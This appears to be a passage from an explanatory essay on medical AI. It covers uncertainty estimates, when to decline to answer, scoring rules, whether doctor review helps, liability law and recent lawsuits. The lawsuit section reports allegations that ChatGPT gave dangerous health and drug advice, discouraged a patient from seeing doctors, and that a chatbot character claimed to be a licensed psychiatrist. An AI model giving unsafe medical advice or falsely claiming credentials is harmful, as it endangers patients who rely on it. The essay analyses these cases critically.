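Researchers can also estimate a program's uncertainty without relying on the confidence it reports. Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, had a program read each chest X-ray 30 times with random parts of its network switched off. When the readings varied widely, the program was less reliable, even if it gave its main answer with high confidence. This variation measures epistemic uncertainty, so it can show that a program has learned too little about a kind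 of image, but not whether the image itself lacks the information needed to settle the diagnosis.

An AI agent then used the results to decide whether to accept each finding or request a check, such as a second reading by a radiologist. Among the half of findings where the X-ray program was least certain, the agent accepted a wrong answer in 8.5% of cases when it received the raw numbers, and in 2.7% when it received a simple label marking the finding as likely or unlikely to be wrong.

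Most of the improvement probably came from accepting fewer findings. The agent requested a check on 84% of the uncertain findings when it was given the warning, up from 66% when it was given the raw numbers. Even if the findings it accepted had been no more reliable than before, its rate of accepted errors would have fallen to about 4%.

### When to decline to answer

A system with good estimates of its own uncertainty can diagnose the clear cases and decline the rest. Suppose it is 95% accurate on 60 of 100 patients and 60% accurate on the other 40. If it diagnoses everyone, it is right for 57 of the first group and 24 of the second, an accuracy of 81%. If it declines to diagnose the second group, its accuracy on the patients it does diagnose is 95%, but the other 40 need to be diagnosed another way.

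Whether this is an improvement depends on how accurate that other route is. If a doctor would correctly diagnose 80% of the 40 patients, 89 of the 100 end up with the right diagnosis. If the patients can only guess, or see a clinician who is right half the time, the total is 77, fewer than the 81 who would be diagnosed correctly if the system answered everyone. The system also has to identify which patients are in the second group. If it declined to answer 40 patients at random, its accuracy on the rest would still be 81%.

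Declining may also be premature if a question would settle the case. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) therefore let three models (Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra) choose between making a diagnosis, asking for one more finding and handing the case to a clinician. Each of 50 artificial patients was presented with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of their findings, for a total of 200 test cases.

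At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 cases. When the models had every finding, Qwen still requested more in half of the cases, while Gemini made a diagnosis in 92%. Uncertainty about the patients' conditions can't explain these differences, because the models had identical information.

Yang and Wu also tested whether the findings Qwen requested were useful. Qwen made a diagnosis 68% of the time after receiving the finding it had requested, compared with 57% after receiving a random one. But the requested findings did not reliably lead to more correct diagnoses. A chatbot may therefore ask a sensible question and then answer with more confidence without being more accurate.

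### Scoring that rewards guessing

When developers judge a system only by its accuracy, declining to answer never improves its score. A wrong answer and no answer both score zero, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than no answer. In the example of 100 patients, the system that answers in every case scores 81, and the one that declines the 40 difficult cases scores 57, although it makes only three errors instead of 19.

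Subtracting points for wrong answers changes this. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses c points, answering with a probability p of being right earns p − c(1 − p) on average. Answering is therefore better than declining only if:

p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of three points for a wrong diagnosis, the system should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. The system that answers everyone then scores 81 − 57 = 24, and the one that sometimes declines scores 57 − 9 = 48. The two would score the same with a penalty of 1.5 points, so choosing the penalty means judging how much worse a wrong diagnosis is than none.

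Scoring only the answered cases creates the opposite problem, because a system could get a perfect score by answering one easy question and declining everything else. Yang and Wu therefore report accuracy together with coverage, the share of cases in which the system makes a diagnosis. They also cite research in which language models often answered even when explicitly given the option to abstain. In the audit with misleading questions, chatbots refused to answer only two of 250, according to ScienceAlert.

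Some tests penalise good conditional advice. In a study described in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, OpenAI's consumer health tool underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but was much more likely to recommend less urgent care when the message played down the symptoms, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). The tool had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions.

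The 52% comes from only four written cases, each in 16 versions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave one version of each case to six other models, in different formats.

| Format | Emergencies rated as less urgent |
|---|---|
| Original wording and instructions | 17% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 50% |
| Patient's wording, one letter | 21% |

Every free answer that counted as an error told the patient to get care the same day. The graders had to classify this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours" because the only more urgent option was to go to the emergency department now. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free answers made more urgent care conditional on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% asked the patient a question.

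The models wrote a new answer for each format, so their advice may have changed along with the scoring. Going to hospital immediately may also be safer than checking first. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend letting models ask questions and giving them prewritten answers before scoring their final advice.

### Does uncertainty alarm or mislead patients?

Mentioning angina to a man who probably has reflux could frighten him into an unnecessary visit to the emergency department. He might also read "probably reflux" and ignore everything after it.

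The evidence that chatbots alarm their users is weak. In the study by Bean and colleagues, participants who used a chatbot did not judge their scenarios to be significantly more urgent than the control group did, and both groups tended to underestimate the urgency. The chatbots' recommendations may be a bigger problem. In the psychiatric cases, 97% of their errors overstated the urgency, and they correctly classified only about 20% of the patients who needed an assessment within a week. If a chatbot tells almost everyone to see a doctor quickly, patients can't tell which warnings to take seriously.

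Patients may also fail to notice when a chatbot is unsure. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 short exchanges with a chatbot about problems such as chest pain and a child's fever. Participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident, even when its answers were tentative. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion.

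Participants trusted inaccurate advice about two points less on a seven-point scale, but did not always recognise it. For a headache with disturbed vision, 36% thought the inaccurate advice was accurate. The study was small, and the answers differed in several ways, so it can't isolate the effect of tone. It also did not compare numerical probabilities with words, or test whether people follow conditional instructions.

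If people overlook a tentative tone, a chatbot should express its uncertainty through the actions it recommends. If it tells the man with reflux symptoms "This may be your heart", he still has to work out what to do. He can act on "see a doctor today if it comes on when you climb stairs" even if he ignores the probability.

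## Do unavoidable errors require human supervision, and who is liable for them?

A chatbot that states its uncertainty well and recommends sensible precautions will still be wrong about some patients. Gershenson argues that overlapping data make some AI errors unavoidable, and infers that human supervision may always be necessary where health is at stake. He also makes the more modest claim that it is too early to let AI prescribe drugs without human oversight.

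The argument that unavoidable errors require human supervision holds only if the supervisor would correct them. If two diseases produce the same findings, a doctor who sees only those findings can't tell them apart. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, a program that follows the best rule calls all 135 patients with a positive test sick and is wrong about 45 of them. If a reviewer with the same test results overruled the program for ten of those patients, the reviewer would correct about three errors and cause about seven.

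### When review makes accuracy worse

Suppose an AI system misdiagnoses 10 of every 100 patients, and six of those errors are unavoidable given the available information. A doctor who reviews the same information catches half of the other four, which removes two errors. But the doctor also wrongly overturns 3% of the 90 correct diagnoses, which adds 2.7 errors. The error rate then rises from 10% to 10.7%.

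Review by someone with the same information reduces errors only if:

share of avoidable errors caught × avoidable error rate > share of correct diagnoses overturned × accuracy

The left side is 2% here, so the doctor would have to overturn fewer than about 2.2% of the correct diagnoses. The table shows the result under other assumptions.

| Change to the example | Errors removed | Errors added | Error rate |
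|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2.7 | 10.7% |
| The doctor overturns only 1% of correct diagnoses | 2 | 0.9 | 8.9% |
| The doctor also examines the patients, which settles two of the six otherwise unavoidable errors | 4 | 2.7 | 8.7% |
| A better AI system makes one avoidable error instead of four | 0.5 | 2.8 | 9.3%, up from 7% |

The last row is difficult to reconcile with Gershenson's inference. As an AI system approaches the limit of accuracy, a reviewer with the same information has fewer errors to catch and more chances to overturn a correct answer. Unavoidable error is therefore, if anything, a reason against this kind of review.

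Review can be worthwhile even if it increases the number of errors. If the two errors removed are missed diseases, the 2.7 added are false alarms, and a missed disease is ten times as bad as a false alarm, review prevents as much harm as 20 false alarms would cause and adds only 2.7. A hospital could also have doctors review only the system's least certain diagnoses. If all ten errors were among 30 such cases, a doctor who corrected two of them and overturned 3% of the 20 correct diagnoses would add only 0.6 errors, and the error rate would fall from 10% to 8.6%.

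### How doctors respond to AI advice

Cardiologists who had EchoNext's help scored lower than the program alone, contrary to Gershenson's expectation that people and machines together will do better than either alone. The cardiologists must therefore have rejected much of the program's correct advice. The Nigerian health workers and the Kenyan clinicians were also poor at judging which advice to follow.

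Doctors can also trust a program too much. *“AI will cure cancer” misunderstands both AI and medicine* (2024) cites a review of 74 studies that found automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer over one's own judgement, in several fields including health care. A reviewer with this bias rarely changes the program's output, so the hospital pays for a check that introduces few errors but also catches few.

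Reviewers' skills may also fade. Yves, the blogger who republished Gershenson's article, thinks having doctors review AI recommendations could be the worst arrangement. She cites a report in *The Lancet* that doctors who used AI during colonoscopies became worse at spotting dangerous polyps on their own. If the reviewer in the example began catching a quarter of the avoidable errors instead of half, the error rate would rise to 11.7%.

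### Better reasons for supervision

The best reason to involve a doctor is that the doctor can gather information the program lacks. Pressing on a painful abdomen or noticing that a patient looks grey adds information, which raises the limit on diagnostic accuracy. This reason holds only as long as the program can't get that information another way, and a nurse or a home test may sometimes be enough.

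Doctors may also notice that a patient is unlike those the program learned from. A program trained on adults with a rash might give a confident answer about a child, and anyone who sees the child would know to distrust the answer. Yves believes she is such a patient because she has several physical oddities that each look minor. Her surgeon agreed that together they made her very unusual. She guesses that 5% to 15% of people are too unusual for AI care, but a program might be better than a hurried doctor at considering minor oddities together.

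Whole systems can fail too, for example when a hospital changes its scanners. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the American Medical Association, told Scientific American that medicine has no standard for monitoring an algorithm's performance once it is in use. Doctors could monitor a system without approving every diagnosis by following up a random sample of 200 patients. They would expect about 20 errors if the system was still wrong 10% of the time and 40 if its error rate had doubled, a difference that chance alone would almost never produce.

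Accountability and consent are other reasons for human supervision. Patients may want somebody who can explain a decision and answer for it. But a doctor who has to approve hundreds of diagnoses a day may take the blame for errors without a real chance to prevent them. On consent, the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* advises care providers to tell patients when they use AI, and to explain its limits, its lack of a medical licence and how it processes patient data. A patient who knows this can ask for a doctor, or decide that quick advice from a program is good enough for a mild cough.

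All of these reasons would apply even if every AI error were avoidable.

### What counts as negligence

To win a malpractice suit, a patient generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor and that this caused harm. An unavoidable error normally doesn't breach this standard, because even the best diagnostician would have made it. Many avoidable errors don't breach it either, because courts compare the doctor with competent colleagues rather than the best possible diagnostician. For example, few would blame a cardiologist for missing an ECG pattern that only EchoNext can detect.

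But an error that is unavoidable with the information in hand can still be negligent if a competent doctor would have obtained more information. Suppose the second test in the earlier example is cheap, harmless and standard practice, and a doctor treats patients on the first result alone. About 43 of the 45 healthy patients treated would have tested negative on the second test, so they could argue that skipping it caused their unnecessary treatment. The other two could not argue this, because they would have tested positive again.

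When AI contributes to an error, the patient may be able to sue several people or companies. Matthew DeCamp, a physician at the University of Colorado, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that courts have hardly tested who is responsible. He finds some reassurance in how medicine already divides responsibility among the maker of a CT scanner, the hospital that buys it, the radiologist who uses it and the doctor who reads the report. ArentFox Schiff warns that doctors who "rubber stamp" AI assessments could face negligence claims, and that institutions which authorise AI tools take on a duty to supervise them.

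A person who consults a chatbot at home has no doctor or hospital to sue, only the developer. Plaintiffs in these cases often rely on product liability, arguing that the product had a defective design or inadequate warnings.

### How a court could tell an unavoidable error from a defect

One wrong answer doesn't show that a system is defective. A system that told everyone to go to hospital would have been right in the plaintiff's case, but it would be useless. The court needs to know how the system and a feasible alternative perform on many similar people, including those who turned out to be well. Suppose experts test three systems on 1,000 conversations like the plaintiff's, in which 10 people have a blood clot.

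| System | Clots missed | Healthy people sent to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant's system | 8 | 20 |
| Alternative A | 3 | 20 |
| Alternative B | 3 | 400 |

Alternative A is good evidence that the defendant's system is defective, because it misses five fewer clots without raising more false alarms. Alternative B misses as few clots as A, but it is better than the defendant's system only if a missed clot is more than 76 times as bad as an unnecessary trip to hospital. A clot that can kill may well be that much worse, but this is a judgement about harm, not a finding that the defendant's system assessed the conversations badly.

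The alternative must also have been possible at the time. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), filed in one of the suits against OpenAI, California law requires manufacturers to warn of dangers that were known or knowable given the science of the day. This resembles the sense of "unavoidable" that depends on present science and needs a date. ArentFox Schiff notes that OpenAI claimed a 71% reduction in factual problems in health answers for GPT-5.5 Instant, announced in May 2026. If that is right, many of the older models' errors were avoidable by the strict test, but OpenAI may not have known how to avoid them in 2024.

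Chatbot errors should be easier to investigate than doctors' errors because the conversation records exactly what the user told the system. Experts can also rerun it as often as they like, provided the model still exists. The plaintiff in the same suit wants the court to order that GPT-4o be destroyed or no longer offered. Destroying every copy would also destroy evidence that other plaintiffs might need.

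Proving causation is harder. Suppose a system makes 10 harmful errors, and a feasible alternative design would have made seven of them too. The system's design therefore caused three of the 10 victims' injuries. If nobody can tell which three, each victim has a 30% chance of being one of them, and all 10 lose in a court that requires a probability above 50%. If the alternative would have made only four of the errors, each victim's chance is 60% and all 10 win, although four would have been harmed anyway.

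### Could it be negligent not to consult AI?

The standard of care changes as doctors adopt new methods, and courts occasionally require a practice before the profession adopts it. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington State Supreme Court held two eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient a simple pressure test for glaucoma, although specialists did not routinely test people under 40. The test was cheap and harmless, and the disease had damaged her sight.

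Judge Learned Hand expressed a similar idea as a formula in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. Suppose that consulting an AI system costs $5, mostly in the doctor's time, and prevents a $500,000 injury in one of every 20,000 visits. The expected benefit is $25 per visit, more than the $5 cost, so under this formula it would be negligent not to consult the system.

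The weak point is P, because no trial has yet shown a clear improvement in patients' health, and doctors who used Prof. Valmed did no better than those who looked things up elsewhere. A court would need evidence about the particular system and the particular kind of patient, and would have to subtract the harm caused by its false alarms. Such a duty could plausibly begin with reading scans, where, for example, AI has found many more pancreatic cancers than radiologists did on scans without dye. Even then, doctors would have to consider the program's answer but would not have to follow it.

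### Compensation without fault

A patient injured by an unavoidable error normally gets no compensation under negligence law, even if the injury is severe. A no-fault scheme could pay the patient without proof of negligence, but existing schemes don't always do so. Sweden and Denmark, for example, pay for many injuries that an experienced specialist would have avoided. This test is more generous than negligence, but it can still exclude errors that nobody could have avoided.

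Suppose that in every million consultations with an AI system, avoidable errors seriously injure 10 people and unavoidable ones injure 20, and that each injury costs $200,000. If every eligible victim claims successfully, the developer pays $2 per consultation when it is liable only for avoidable errors and $6 when it is liable for all errors. Halving the avoidable errors saves $1 per consultation in both cases, so liability for unavoidable errors doesn't weaken the incentive to prevent avoidable ones. It also gives the developer an incentive to prevent errors that are currently unavoidable, for instance by having the system ask another question or recommend a blood test.

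It also gives the developer a reason to turn away the sickest people, who are most likely to be seriously harmed by an error. Someone would still have to separate the harm caused by the error from the harm the disease would have caused anyway. Insurance has similar effects if premiums depend on a system's record, but if every developer pays the same premium, the careful ones subsidise the rest.

### Prescriptions without a doctor

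In a pilot programme in Utah, a chatbot from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions with no doctor involved. No US state had allowed this before, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026). The state's medical board wants the pilot stopped. State and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026), but Utah officials waived the requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene. In October 2026, *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) still described the state's regulators as letting algorithms handle routine renewals to ease a shortage of clinicians. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in early 2025 would go further and let AI systems prescribe medicines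 autonomously.

Renewing a prescription is usually easier than writing the first one, because a doctor has already made the diagnosis. The main danger is that something has changed since then, such as the patient's kidney function. A doctor who approved the renewal from the same patient answers would be no more likely than the chatbot to detect the change, but a blood test would help either of them. The pilot's safety therefore depends less on who approves a renewal than on which questions and tests come first, and on how often doctors make the same mistakes.

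### The lawsuits over chatbot health advice

Plaintiffs filed all of the following suits in 2026, and their claims are unproven allegations.

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in July. He says that GPT-4o diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and told him to rest in a recliner and move little. When he mentioned tenderness in his groin, it allegedly replied that this was "not something dangerous". The next day he nearly died of a pulmonary embolism. His doctors thought his immobility had probably caused it. He also says that the chatbot advised him to see a doctor less often as the conversations went on.

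An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in Reuters' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. He added that treating chatbots as "the whole story" behind people's medical decisions oversimplifies the problem. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026.

If Winters' account is accurate, the limits of diagnostic accuracy would be a poor defence. Long immobility is a well-known cause of clots, and the chatbot had this information about the patient because it had recommended the immobility. A clot may still have been unlikely, but doctors readily investigate possible clots because they are so dangerous. The right advice was probably to get an examination, whatever the most likely diagnosis was. A full record of the conversations might change this assessment.

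Winters also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, and of breaking a California law against AI systems that imply a licensed professional is giving the advice. He argues that breaking either law creates a presumption of negligence, which OpenAI would have to rebut. But the law on AI systems took effect in January 2026, almost six months after his embolism.

Two other suits concern drugs more than diagnosis. The family of Samuel Nelson, a student who died of an overdose, alleges that ChatGPT recommended combining Xanax with kratom, a plant-based drug. OpenAI calls the situation heartbreaking and says the version he used is no longer available, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). David Rosenthal, a Washington man who was hospitalized with mental health problems, says that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines and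 doses and reassured him when he ignored his doctor, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*.

Pennsylvania is suing Character Technologies, whose platform lets users create chatbot characters. One of them, "Emilie", allegedly told a state investigator that it was a licensed psychiatrist. Duane Morris' *No AI Law, No Problem* points out that the suit relies on the state's decades-old Medical Practice Act rather than a new AI statute. In a case like this, the accuracy of the advice hardly matters, because a person without a licence may not practise medicine even if every diagnosis is right.

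On October 14, eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI, following one by Florida in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, and dangerous medical advice is one of their examples. Under this charge, even an unavoidable error could count against a company, because a developer that overstates a system's reliability in its advertising misleads customers whether or not anyone could have built a better system.

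*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by saying it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry, and believes "no system can be perfect". That last point is true of any system that gives medical advice, but it is a valid response only to complaints about errors that better design, better questions or an honest warning could not have prevented.
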